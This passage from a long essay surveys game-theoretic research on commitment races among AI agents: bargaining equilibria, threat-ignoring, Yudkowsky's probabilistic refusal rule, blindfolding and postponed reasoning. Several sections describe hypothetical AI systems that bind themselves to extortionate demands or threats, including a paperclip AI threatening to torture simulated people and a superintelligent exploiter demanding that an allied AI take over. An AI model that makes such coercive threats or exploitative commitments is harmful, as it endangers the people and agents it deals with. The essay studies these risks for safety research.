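| Only Bob | 9% | 5 |
| Both | 1% | 0 |

Asking for 5.5 brings Alice about 5.2 on average, so she overreaches, and Bob has the same incentive. Dutta proves that whenever the chance of a prohibitive cost of backing down is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Whatever that chance is, there is also an equilibrium in which the bargainers make incompatible demands and get nothing if neither can back down. If each has a 90% chance of being unable to back down, they then lose everything 81% of the time.

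Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, found even worse results. Their bargainers can make a binding commitment at a small cost or stay flexible. A flexible bargainer takes whatever a committed one leaves, and two flexible bargainers divide the prize in some given way. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, gives a short version of the reasoning. In the ten-point game, with an even split between flexible agents, it goes like this:

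1. Committing to 5 or less never pays. A flexible agent gets at least as much and saves the cost.
2. Each agent can therefore assume that the other will either stay flexible or commit to more than 5. Any two commitments will clash.
3. Alice could commit to 7, but she does better by committing to all 10 with probability 70% and otherwise staying flexible. If Bob is flexible, this averages 8.5 points instead of 7. If he has committed, she would get nothing by committing to 7, whereas now she pays the cost less often and sometimes gets what he has left.
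4. A similar mixture beats every other demand between 5 and 10. The only options left are to commit to everything and to stay flexible.

If commitments never fail, this reasoning leaves three possible outcomes: Alice takes everything, Bob takes everything, or both choose at random whether to commit and usually clash. Suppose a player loses 0.1 points by committing. When both choose at random, each has to commit 98% of the time for the other to be indifferent, so they clash 96% of the time and expect only 0.1 points each. If the loss were 1 point, they would clash 64% of the time. Only this loss deters them from committing, so reducing it makes clashes more likely. This is worrying for programs that can bind themselves by editing a line of code.

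Less reliable commitments can make the outcome worse. Suppose an attempt to commit works 95% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent flexible. If Bob tries to commit to demanding everything and Alice stays flexible, she gets 5 points in the 5% of cases where he fails, or 0.25 on average. If she tries too, she averages about 0.39 after the 0.1-point deduction for trying, because she sometimes succeeds when he fails. She also does better by trying if Bob stays flexible. The same is true for Bob, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which one side gives way, and both try and clash about 90% of the time.

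Miettinen and Perea, in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2010), explain that an aggressive commitment leaves the other side so little that it is worth betting on even a small loophole in the commitment. Ellingsen and Miettinen had earlier concluded, in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), that the only viable alternative to costly conflict was a strongly unequal relationship in which one party has authority over the other.

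These results depend on how commitments work. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment is just as likely to hold whether it is to 6 points or to 10. Dutta's 2011 paper also considers bargainers whose costs of backing down can take any value in a range. Both sides learn these costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand then makes the other side more likely to stand firm, because conceding would leave it with less. This discourages extreme demands and can prevent disagreement altogether, for instance when both sides face the same uncertain cost.

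### Agents who never meet

In Crawford's and Dutta's models, bargainers see each other's demands and then get another chance to choose. Alice and Bob each act once, so they have no later stage at which to concede. Either could adopt a rule that includes concessions, but the rule would have to specify in advance when to concede, and the other could exploit that.

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a flexible bargainer can see the other's commitment, but Bob has to predict Alice's. If he fails to predict it and asks for 5, her commitment alone is enough to prevent a deal, even though he was willing to give way. Having to predict commitments makes committing less attractive than in the model, but also makes waiting less safe.

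The commit-or-wait game assumes that Alice and Bob get 5 each if both stay flexible, but nothing guarantees this even split. Two agents who each wait to respond to the other may be in a loop with several consistent solutions, and their wish to be flexible doesn't determine which one they reach.

In economists' bargaining models, the players know that they are moving simultaneously and that the other side is rational. Alice and Bob, however, may disagree about the order of their decisions. If each believes that it comes first in logical time, both may demand 9, seeing no risk in it. They may also be wrong about what kind of agent they face. The four-step argument fails at the second step if Bob might have committed to exactly 5 as a matter of principle, because Alice could then get 5 by asking for 5 and nothing by asking for more.

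Some economic models avoid conflicting commitments, but they rely on conditions that don't hold for Alice and Bob. Miettinen and Perea study bargainers who take turns making offers and whose commitments lapse after each round. Whoever makes the first offer gains nothing by committing, so the commitments never conflict and the two sides agree immediately. Alice and Bob have no fixed turns, and their commitments don't lapse.

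Pei considers bargainers who divide a new prize in every period. If neither commits, they repeat the last division they reached. When the bargainers are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period. A bargainer who stays flexible to avoid that loss risks letting the other take everything and set a precedent, so committing to half protects them. Alice and Bob, however, bargain only once. Even if they treat smaller versions of their game as earlier rounds, they may not have the same rounds in mind.

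Humans seem to clash less than theory predicts. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes an experiment in which pairs of people divided 12 euros. One proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit in advance to a minimum share. A self-interested responder should have claimed 10 euros, but most claimed about half or a little more.

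In another version, both people committed simultaneously. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing but did so anyway, and both sides stayed close to an even split. In later rounds, pairs wasted almost no money in either version with commitments, while rejected offers remained a significant problem in the version without them. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results.

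Commitments can therefore help people who already share an idea of what is fair, even a simple one. Because the proposer gets 2 euros without a deal, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both give the proposer 7 euros and the responder 5, but the participants settled near an equal split of 6 each. They also played repeatedly with different strangers, so they could learn what people usually demanded. Agents that commit before learning about anyone else don't have this opportunity.

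### Committing before becoming wise

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may make foolish commitments, because they have an incentive to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. At that point they may not yet understand something that is obvious to us, such as that a rule to punish every departure from the Nash solution might lead to a pointless war. Even if they are wiser than us, they may make mistakes that we haven't thought of.

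As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't make the threat binding. A young AI system might be able to make such a threat binding, and would then still be bound by it when it knew better.

Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or let it continue. In a short version, with Alice moving first, the payoffs might be:

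| When the game stops | Alice gets | Bob gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice stops at turn 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at turn 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Alice stops at turn 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bob stops at turn 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

At turn 4, Bob would stop because he prefers 4 points to 3. Alice foresees this and would stop at turn 3. By the same reasoning, Bob would stop at turn 2, so Alice stops at turn 1 and gets 1 point. Both would have done better by continuing to the end. In a commitment race, continuing means learning more about the world and each other, and stopping means making a commitment. Both agents gain if they keep learning, but each gains by committing just before the other does.

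Kokotajlo's reply explains the war over bargaining solutions well. Neither system wanted the war, and either could have avoided it by thinking longer about how reasonable agents might disagree. But the objection also overlooks cases where nobody makes a mistake. In the commit-or-wait game, Alice and Bob know all the payoffs and know they will probably clash, yet each still commits 80% of the time. Greater wisdom would help them only if it changed how they respond to commitments or gave them a way to coordinate.

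Another objection is that an AI system that falls for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it, and suggests looking for other arguments of this form that AI systems might fall for. The comparison is also a little unfair, because an agent does gain by committing first if it is right that the other side will probably wait and then give way.

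A third objection is that threats and costly fights are rather rare in human society, so we might expect the same of AI systems. Kokotajlo gives several reasons for doubt. Programs can easily commit themselves and make those commitments credible. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than humans, so they have less to fear from making threats. Concern for their reputations may also restrain them less. A sufficiently devastating threat can make it worth giving in even if that looks weak, and an AI system may not believe that other powerful agents exist to exploit its weakness. Humans also do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them.

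Kokotajlo worries that commitment races could cause enormous losses, especially if acausal trade is real, but isn't certain that they are a big problem and doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default outcome. If we built an AI system that shared our values but got into fights with agents holding other values across the multiverse, we might wish we had built one that cared only about making paperclips.

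## Refusing unfair demands

Committing to a demand for 9 helps an agent only if the other agent gives way, so an obvious defence is to be an agent that doesn't give way. Philosophers had worked out both this defence and its main danger well before anyone wrote about logical time.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines people who can't deceive each other and never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. Suppose one of them says "I shall do X unless you do Y". Parfit calls this a threat if doing X would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the listener.

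In such a world, a person could gain a lot by becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats. Everyone would believe their threats, so they could refuse to cooperate unless they got the largest share of the gains, and the others would let them have it rather than lose everything.

In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one of them is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow it up. By threatening to explode the bomb, the owner forces the other to work as a slave. Killing the owner wouldn't help, because the bomb goes off unless the owner regularly dials a secret number. The owner has to leave the slave's life just worth living, since otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. (Alice leaves Bob 1 point for the same reason.)

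Parfit's answer is for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats, even when doing so will be worse for them. Once the owner can see that the slave has changed, another threat would only get both of them killed, so the owner stops making threats. This works even though the owner committed first. It might not have worked if the owner had thought further ahead and vowed to keep making threats no matter how the slave changed.

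Then, by bad luck, the owner forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave hands over a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, the owner carries it out, and both die. In acausal bargaining, a wrong prediction could have the same effect as the owner's lapse of memory.

Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to give up the coconut, because refusing was disastrous for the slave and better for no one. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes how Gauthier first accepted that refusing was rational, and later allowed people to abandon a disposition once they learn that acquiring it has made their lives worse. Parfit replied with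 a new version of the story, in which being a threat-ignorer had earlier saved the slave's life. Acquiring the disposition was then worthwhile overall, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that the slave should die over a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

Others can predict what an agent will do without settling whether Parfit is right. But an agent that agrees with him has good reason to drop its disposition to refuse threats when one arrives, so others may doubt that it will refuse. Parfit suggests that, to be credible, people might have to make themselves believe that ignoring threats is always rational.

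Parfit also considers what happens if everyone changes. As long as nobody else ignores threats, a threat-fulfiller gains a lot, while someone who only ignores threats can at best avoid losses. Parfit thinks each person would probably do better by becoming both, whatever the others do. But if everyone does so, threats no longer gain them anything, and the risk of a fatal mistake remains. They may all end up worse off than if nobody had changed, as can happen in a commitment race.

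### Giving way some of the time

A threat-ignorer never gives way, so it can be fatal if the other side lapses and makes even one threat. But a threat can be a bad idea for the person making it even if it usually works. Suppose the owner threatens to explode the bomb unless the slave hands over a coconut. The owner would lose 1,000 by exploding the bomb, and a coconut is worth 1. If the slave refuses at random once in every 500 threats, the owner loses 2 on average per threat and gains less than 1. This deters the owner, and if the owner lapsed and made a threat anyway, the slave would still survive 99.8% of the time.

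Yudkowsky proposed a rule of this kind in a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*. His example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Let F be the share the responder considers fair for the proposer, and D the share the proposer demands. If D is larger than F, the responder accepts with a probability just under F/D. The proposer then expects slightly less than D × F/D = F, and would have done at least as well by asking for F.

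Bob can follow this rule in the ten-point game if he can predict Alice's demand. Accepting means asking for whatever she leaves, and refusing means asking for 5 and letting the deal fail. With F equal to 5, and ignoring the small margin in "just under", the averages are:

| Alice demands | Bob gives way | Alice expects | Bob expects | Points wasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
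| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

These are the same percentages that Alice needed to exceed for a hard demand to pay. Bob stays just below them.

If Alice's demand is already fixed, Bob would do better by always accepting it. He would get 4 points instead of 3.33 against a demand for 6, and 1 instead of 0.56 against a demand for 9. He gives up the difference to make hard demands unprofitable for Alice. Always refusing would also make them unprofitable, but he would then get nothing from an Alice who demanded 6 because she honestly thought it was fair.

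Yudkowsky's rule isn't meant as retaliation. In a story he wrote, children learn it while dividing sweets, and a child whose offer is refused understands the refusal as a disagreement about what is fair, not a punishment. In the story, the responder also lowers the probability of accepting a little further as the demand grows, so that the proposer does slightly worse with each extra sweet they ask for.

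The rule can make honest disagreements much less costly. Suppose Alice thinks that 6 points is a fair share for her, Bob thinks 5 is, and both follow the rule. Bob gives way to her 6 with probability 5/6. Alice thinks he deserves only 4, so she gives way to his 5 with probability 4/5. If they randomise independently, there are four possible outcomes:

| Who gives way | Chance | Alice gets | Bob gets |
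| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 67% | 5 | 4 |
| Only Bob | 17% | 6 | 4 |
| Only Alice | 13% | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 3% | 0 | 0 |

On average, Alice gets 5 and Bob gets 4. Each receives what the other considers fair for them, and together they lose the 1 point by which their claims overlap. If both had insisted on their claims, they would have lost all 10. Alice can't gain by pretending to believe that 7 is her fair share, because she would still average 5 while Bob's average fell to 3.

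The rule also helps if only one side follows it. In the earlier example of two conflicting bargaining solutions, Alice insisted on 10 and Bob thought she should get 7.69, so both got nothing. If Bob followed the rule, he would accept her demand 77% of the time. Alice would average 7.69 and Bob about 5.4.

Bob needs a source of randomness that Alice can't predict. If she could predict his die roll, she would demand 9 when he was going to give in and 5 otherwise, and get about 7.2 on average. This is a serious requirement when the agents can run each other's code.

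Bob must also know roughly how Alice would fare if the deal failed. Dividing F by D is correct only if she gets 0 when he refuses. If she would lose 10 points instead, he could accept a demand for 9 up to 79% of the time and leave her with no more than 5 on average. But if she could get 5 points elsewhere after a failed deal, refusing would not deter her at all. Parfit's threat-ignorers have the same weakness, since they can't deter someone who loses nothing by carrying out a warning.

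### Why committing earlier doesn't help

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. Under his rule, Bob's chance of giving way depends on F and D, not on when Alice chose her demand or whether she can still change it.

Suppose Alice commits to demanding 9 before she has thought about Bob at all, so her decision is logically earlier than his. A narrow consequentialist in Bob's position would always take the remaining 1 point, but Bob accepts just under 5/9 of the time, as he would have if she had demanded 9 after years of thought. Alice can gain by committing first only if the second agent responds in a way that rewards her for it, which Bob does not do.

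Yudkowsky also doesn't try to work out what the other side would hate most so he can threaten them with it in return. Two agents who follow his rule may lose some deals, but they don't end up in the all-out war that Kokotajlo described.

Kokotajlo agreed and replied that this was why the post had been about narrow consequentialists. Agents that deserve to be called rational will probably handle such cases well, but the AI systems people build may not. Experts asked today what rationality is will offer causal or evidential decision theory, or the best responses of standard game theory. An AI system may also pick up such ideas early because they work well when it acts alone. By the time it can rewrite itself into something better, it may already be thinking about commitment races and be in one.

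### When the other side doesn't adjust

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) considers the common proposal to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or the other side chooses its policy in response to one's own, and DiGiovanni doubts that either condition holds.

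Bob doesn't let his policy depend on Alice's, because he doesn't want her to exploit him. Alice may reason the same way. If she thinks many agents will comply with an unconditional demand, she may commit to 9 without finding out whether Bob is one of them, in which case his rule can't influence her.

Even if she does take it into account, a policy of giving way just under F/D of the time may deter her very little. Suppose she has to choose one demand to make of everyone she might face. Some of these agents always give way, and the rest follow a version of Yudkowsky's rule. If she demands 5, she gets 5 from all of them. Whether 9 is better depends on how often the rule-followers give way and how many pushovers there are:

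| Rule-followers give way to 9 | Alice's average against them | Share of pushovers above which 9 pays | What a rule-follower gets from a fixed 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% of the time | 4.95 | 1% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 11% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 41% | 0.25 |
| Never | 0 | 56% | 0 |

When the rule-followers give way 55% of the time, Alice loses almost nothing by demanding 9 from them. She will make that demand if she thinks slightly more than one agent in a hundred is a pushover. Bob can deter her much better by always refusing a 9, and he loses at most about half a point by doing so. He would lose more than 3 points by always refusing a 6. He might therefore stay close to F/D for small disagreements and refuse extreme demands nearly every time.

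However often Bob refuses, he can't deter an Alice who has already committed, or one who is convinced that most agents are pushovers.

Yudkowsky supported his view with a comparison to the Prisoner's Dilemma. He invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two superintelligent agents who knew all about each other would have to defect. He recommended being just as suspicious of the idea that whoever moves logically first gets $9.

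DiGiovanni objects that the two problems differ in kind. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. Programs that read each other's code can provide one. In bargaining, the players want different outcomes, and greater ability won't necessarily make them agree.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post added that even the Prisoner's Dilemma involves bargaining if the players can use a shared lottery. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. Alice could use her program to insist on a lottery with a 60% chance that she defects while Bob cooperates and a 40% chance that both cooperate. She would average 3.6 and he would average 1.2, which is still better for him than mutual defection.

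### Punishing an idea of fairness

Bob's rule gives Alice a reason to act on his idea of fairness. Soto objected that Alice can do the same to Bob by checking which idea of fairness his policy uses and punishing him according to how far it is from her own.

Suppose Alice thinks 7 is a fair share for her. If Bob would always let her have 7, she asks for 7 and he gets 3. If he would treat 7 as unfair, she demands 9, and his own rule leaves him with about 0.56. He would therefore gain by adopting her idea of fairness. Alice loses almost nothing by following this policy, because Bob's rule gives her nearly 5 when she demands 9, and she would get only 5 by demanding what he considers fair.

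Both policies are designed for an opponent who will adjust. According to Soto, an agent that expects the other side to be one level less sophisticated than itself will try to shape the other side's incentives, while an agent that expects the other side to be one level more sophisticated will try to best-respond. Soto doesn't think either approach is clearly more rational, and regards the choice between them as a fundamental trade-off in bargaining.

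Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would play a game in which whoever picks the higher level of sophistication gets $9. He expects sufficiently smart agents to act in ways that give an opponent no reason to try to be more sophisticated than they are, once both have reached some minimum level. If an opponent were stupid enough to compete this way, he would refuse any offer below $9, whatever level the opponent picked.

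Soto accepted that a superintelligence could follow such a policy, but asked why most of them would. The principle that a policy shouldn't reward sophistication is itself an idea of fairness, one step more abstract than an even split, and agents could disagree about it too. A young superintelligence might decide to be stubborn because it believed that most others were simulating it and would give their best response. Soto would be much more optimistic if convinced that agents don't end up with trapped priors like this one. The refuser is also worse off, since someone who turns down $1 out of $10 loses that dollar.

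Yudkowsky's reply shows that some agents would give nobody a reason to escalate. That is enough to prevent escalation if the other side learns it faces such an agent before committing. If it commits before learning this, the outcome depends on what it believed about other agents, and his argument doesn't establish what that will be.

### From one game to a decision theory

Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution even in theory. Dai had thought about it on and off since 2009 without making much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to generalise that reasoning and build it into a decision theory, even informally. Dai thought the real solution might be for everyone to try to win the races as cleverly as they could, or some messy mixture of racing and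 cooperating.

Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties a solution would need, which was enough to rule out some naive proposals. For example, his rule takes F as given. The even split is an obvious choice for F in the ten-point game, but a general theory would need a way to determine F when the agents' positions differ.

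Kokotajlo thought there might be no simple algorithm that does well among many different agents who can learn about each other and rewrite themselves. Most humans might outperform the best standard decision theory in such a world. Kokotajlo therefore suggested looking at other kinds of algorithm, such as a wise and virtuous human with excellent tools, who could consult the decision theories when they seemed useful.

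Kokotajlo also suggested giving an ordinary expected-value maximiser a nearly absolute constraint against being exploited. One part of the agent would judge whether an imagined situation counted as exploitation, and the agent would avoid any action that this part flagged strongly enough. With this constraint, Bob would refuse Alice's demand for 9 even though accepting would give him a point.

Such an agent is only as safe as its judgement of what counts as exploitation. An opponent with a copy of Bob could search for a deal that takes most of his points but that he wouldn't recognize as exploitation. Kokotajlo thought this might not be hard to fix. The agent could treat any deal found by such a search as exploitation, which would leave it vulnerable only when it didn't know the opponent had a copy. It could also revise its idea of exploitation through moral reasoning, as long as it checked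 that reasoning for attempts to exploit it.

A commenter doubted that the constraint would work reliably, because potential exploiters may have nearly absolute constraints of their own against settling for a fair share. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation means the exploiter benefits, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, though others may still hurt it even when they gain nothing. The commenter agreed but added that an agent that harms itself by carrying out a threat isn't necessarily stupid, since the commitment may have looked worthwhile when the agent made it. They expected such commitments to be rare, because an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to make one.

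### Agents that turn themselves into rocks

If a rock had "give me 9" written on it, refusing would seem pointless, because the rock can't learn from the refusal. An agent that can make itself as unresponsive as a rock might then collect 9 from everyone. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, discusses this argument for racing to commit.

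A commenter on the post replied that refusing punishes the decision to become a rock. Bob is bargaining with whoever made that decision, even if only the rock is left by the time he refuses. If many agents tried to hide where their rocks came from, most of the rocks in such games would be former bargainers, and Bob would have good reason to suspect every rock he met.

Whether Bob gains by refusing unfair demands depends on how many agents this deters. Suppose that, if he always gave way, he would meet a certain number of rocks demanding 9 and get 1 point from each. If he follows Yudkowsky's rule, some of the agents behind the rocks foresee this and ask for 5 instead. He gets 5 points from each of these agents and, on average, about 0.56 from each remaining rock, so the rule is better for him if it deters more than 10% of the agents. For rocks demanding 6, it must deter more than 40%, because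 giving way would get him 4 points from each.

The post's own answer was that powerful agents could avoid learning about each other's commitments until they had made their own, so they had no need to rush. Its author later became less certain of this, giving it a 75% chance of working, and three days after that wrote that the argument might have a fatal flaw. Bob could refuse unfair demands except those from agents that became rocks before they could know about the exception. This gets him a point from each such rock and doesn't seem to encourage anyone to become one. But if agents like Bob make this exception, an agent that turns itself into a rock in ignorance wins, so committing before thinking is again rewarded.

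The commenter's argument avoids this flaw only if Bob's refusals can influence agents that know almost nothing about him. The post's author at first thought this was impossible when the other agent was too simple to simulate Bob, but on reflection thought that Bob's decisions might be built from simpler algorithms, some of which the other agent could imagine.

The human in Soares and Fallenstein's game wrote 9 because they believed that powerful predictors give way. If they had believed that such predictors usually refuse, 9 would have looked like a bad idea. Bob's refusal can therefore help him against simple opponents if their beliefs about agents in general depend on what agents like him actually do. If those beliefs are only guesses, refusing would lose him his point and gain him nothing.

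### Whether capable agents would agree on what is fair

Most of these problems would disappear if all sufficiently capable agents arrived at the same idea of fairness and expected each other to do so. Capable reasoners tend to converge on the most effective methods for many kinds of problem, but DiGiovanni gives several reasons why bargaining may be an exception.

Agents may have to make important bargaining decisions long before they reach their peak capability, especially in a commitment race. Even if they accept the same decision theory, they may apply it differently, for instance by modeling the situation in different ways or paying attention to different evidence about each other. Bob's decision to be fair then gives him little reason to think that Alice has decided the same.

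What "most effective" means in bargaining is also unclear, because it depends on whom an agent bargains with. One agent might learn to bargain in a population where 60% give way to a demand for 9 and the rest always refuse. It would average 5.4 points by demanding 9, so it would learn to do so. Another might learn where only 40% give way. Demanding 9 would earn it an average of only 3.6, so it would learn to ask for 5. If the two later met, each would use the method that had worked well for it, and both would get nothing.

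Competition might still favour fairness, but DiGiovanni expects it to favour visible commitments to fair demands, since these get an agent better offers. A commitment doesn't affect demands that others choose before they can observe it, so DiGiovanni doubts that competition would strongly favour agents that commit to fair demands when others can't observe the commitment.

There are also reasons for optimism. DiGiovanni doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical deals. Kokotajlo adds that human cultures have developed ideas of fairness that help very different people coordinate, and that history offers evidence about how well these ideas work. AI systems probably won't start out as narrow consequentialists unless someone deliberately builds them to be.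 As more agents have defences against exploitation, anyone who bullies gains less, because a bully would get into many fights and others might gang up on it.

These considerations make agreement fairly likely in cases like the ten-point game, where an even split is the only symmetrical division that uses all the points. They are less reassuring when the positions are lopsided and several bargaining solutions look fair. Both DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo expect capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but they consider the risk serious enough to work on. DiGiovanni objects mainly to how confidently others dismiss it.

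### Learning about threats from humans

Dai found Kokotajlo's expectations too optimistic because humans are "kind of terrible" at dealing with threats. Many people give in to threats of hell that Dai considers empty. Film heroes routinely give in to villains, governments often negotiate with terrorists, and most philosophers seem inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. AI systems that learn from humans how to handle threats, or leave such decisions to humans, may do no better. They may even do worse, since future threats could be very different from any that humans have faced.

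Kokotajlo agreed that humans are bad at this but noted that society mostly works anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. AI systems might similarly squabble, set up norms and eventually form a stable government. Kokotajlo also thought that systems that learned from humans could in principle surpass them, depending on how they learned. But systems that simply deferred to humans would be about as good as those humans, and Kokotajlo considered this one of the most likely ways for AI to lead to really nasty conflict.

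Dai replied that exploitation could become much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, because they need the labour and want to avoid a rebellion. A superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over. Even an exploiter too far away to reach them could make this demand acausally. No government could suppress such threats the way governments suppress kidnapping, so the victims would have to rely on their own ability to refuse.

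Dai saw two ways to improve the odds. AI systems could learn from people with better intuitions about such problems, possibly AI safety researchers, who more often favour taking one box. Or humans could work out how they make progress on philosophical questions in general, so that AI systems could do the same and go further. But Dai noted that if decision theory has no simple and elegant solution, a simple account of how to do philosophy also becomes much less likely.

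## Controlling what is learned and keeping commitments open

An agent that can't trust itself to refuse a hard demand might try to avoid learning about it. Or it might commit early but leave itself a way to change the commitment when it learns something important. Supporters of each approach hope it would let agents take their time.

### Blindfolds

In Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver sees it. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* pointed out that the other driver can therefore use a blindfold as a defence. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the steering wheel. But they can't react if the other car keeps coming, so the commenter suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps when the other car swerves. Two drivers with blindfolds and scanners would be playing ordinary Chicken again, without the race to commit.

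Kokotajlo replied that a driver with only a blindfold beats a driver who also has a scanner. The driver with the scanner hears no beep and swerves, while the other drives straight. If each driver expects the other to use a scanner, both may leave theirs at home and crash. The commenter answered that leaving the scanner at home helps only if the other driver knows about it. Otherwise the driver has given up information that might have prevented a crash.

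Alice and Bob can each choose not to simulate the other. The commenter thought this made the defence stronger, because either side can cut the connection, and they will bargain only if both expect to gain. Kokotajlo objected that if Bob refuses to simulate Alice, she can still simulate him. She then learns that he will act on his existing beliefs whatever she does, so her best response is to accommodate him. Refusing to simulate is therefore much like making a commitment, and agents could race to do that too.

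A blindfold also doesn't make Bob's own demand fair. Like Alice earlier, he does best by demanding 9 if he thinks more than 5/9 of agents will foresee the demand and give way.

Hard demands are less attractive if neither agent can learn about the other before choosing a demand. Alice's demand for 9 then succeeds only if Bob asks for 1 without knowing anything about her. If he expects every agent to demand either 5 or 9, he will ask for 1 only if he thinks more than 80% of them demand 9. Two agents with less extreme beliefs would both ask for 5.

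This works less well when the positions are lopsided and no division stands out. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni notes that two updateless agents who avoid learning each other's demands are basically back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. The more each expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to drive on, and they may not start from the same beliefs. If Alice expects everyone to use the Nash solution and Bob expects everyone to use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they won't notice the mismatch in time because neither has learned the other's demand.

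Bob can put on a blindfold without help from Alice, so the method doesn't depend on communication. But the blindfold influences her only if she can tell that he is wearing it. It also rules out many useful deals that depend on prediction. If Bob refuses to work out what Alice would do, he can't spend 3 units on her aims on condition that she would spend 2 on his.

### Postponing thoughts about hostile agents

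Kokotajlo suggested a partial blindfold to ease the dilemma of fixing a policy early or late. The agent would keep running its logical inductor and studying bargaining, but would put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might do until it had found and adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties. Kokotajlo thought things might mostly work out if agents were smart enough to do this before they came across too much information about each other.

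The earlier example with four stages of thought shows how this could help. Longer thought improved Alice's policy, but it also made her more likely to learn of Bob's demand for 9 and yield to it. Suppose that by avoiding the subject she cuts the chance of learning about his demand to a quarter at every stage. The last column also assumes that she can't perfect a bargaining policy without thinking about her opponents, so she always loses at least 1.5 points to a poor policy.

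| Stage at which Alice fixes her policy | Original value | Value if she avoids the subject | Value if this also limits her policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Third | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

In both cases she thinks for longer and does better than before. But the gain depends on her recognising and avoiding a dangerous line of reasoning before she learns anything from it. As Soto observed, even the basic incentives of a game can reveal something about the other player's strategy.

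Alice can postpone looking without a message from Bob, and he doesn't have to know she is doing it. But if he has already committed to 9 and she has settled on 5 without learning this, they will clash. If he postpones too, both will probably have better policies when they look, but those policies may still be incompatible.

### The argument that nobody has to hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* goes further and argues that agents are under no real time pressure. It begins with a story set in 2050, in which a friendly superintelligence simulates alternative histories and one simulation contains an AI that cares only about paperclips. That AI announces that it will one day simulate the people watching it, and will torture them if they don't make paperclips. They check its code and find that it would carry out the threat. Switching off the simulation doesn't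 help, because a similar AI may exist somewhere else.

The people in the story should have bound themselves to refuse all threats before they ran any simulations, so that the paperclip AI would have gained nothing by threatening them. According to the post, an agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and learns its commitment, and before its own deliberations have used too much computing power for the other side to simulate them. Neither deadline seems urgent for an agent with a supercomputer the size of a solar system.

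Agents could then spend as long as they liked choosing a sensible demand, such as about half, before looking at each other. Real agents come from complicated processes such as evolution, so the post's author thought it would be extremely easy to avoid simulating one.

The author became less confident in the argument within a day. It assumes that both sides can think clearly about what to demand without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough for a threat to reach them. For example, Alice can't choose a sensible demand without some idea of what others are likely to accept, and that idea may already be a rough model of Bob.

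The more serious flaw was the exception for rocks, which rewards agents that rushed to make demands in ignorance. The exception in effect sets a third deadline, the moment an agent discovers that such demands succeed. No agent can deliberately hurry to meet this deadline, because an agent with that reason to hurry already knows that such demands succeed and has therefore missed it.

After finding the flaw, the author made only the weaker claim that the post's scheme of graduated punishment would stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster. The original argument also depends on what the other side does. Alice can wait before looking at Bob, but waiting leads to a deal only if he also chooses a moderate demand, and neither can ask the other to do so.

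### Commitments with conditions

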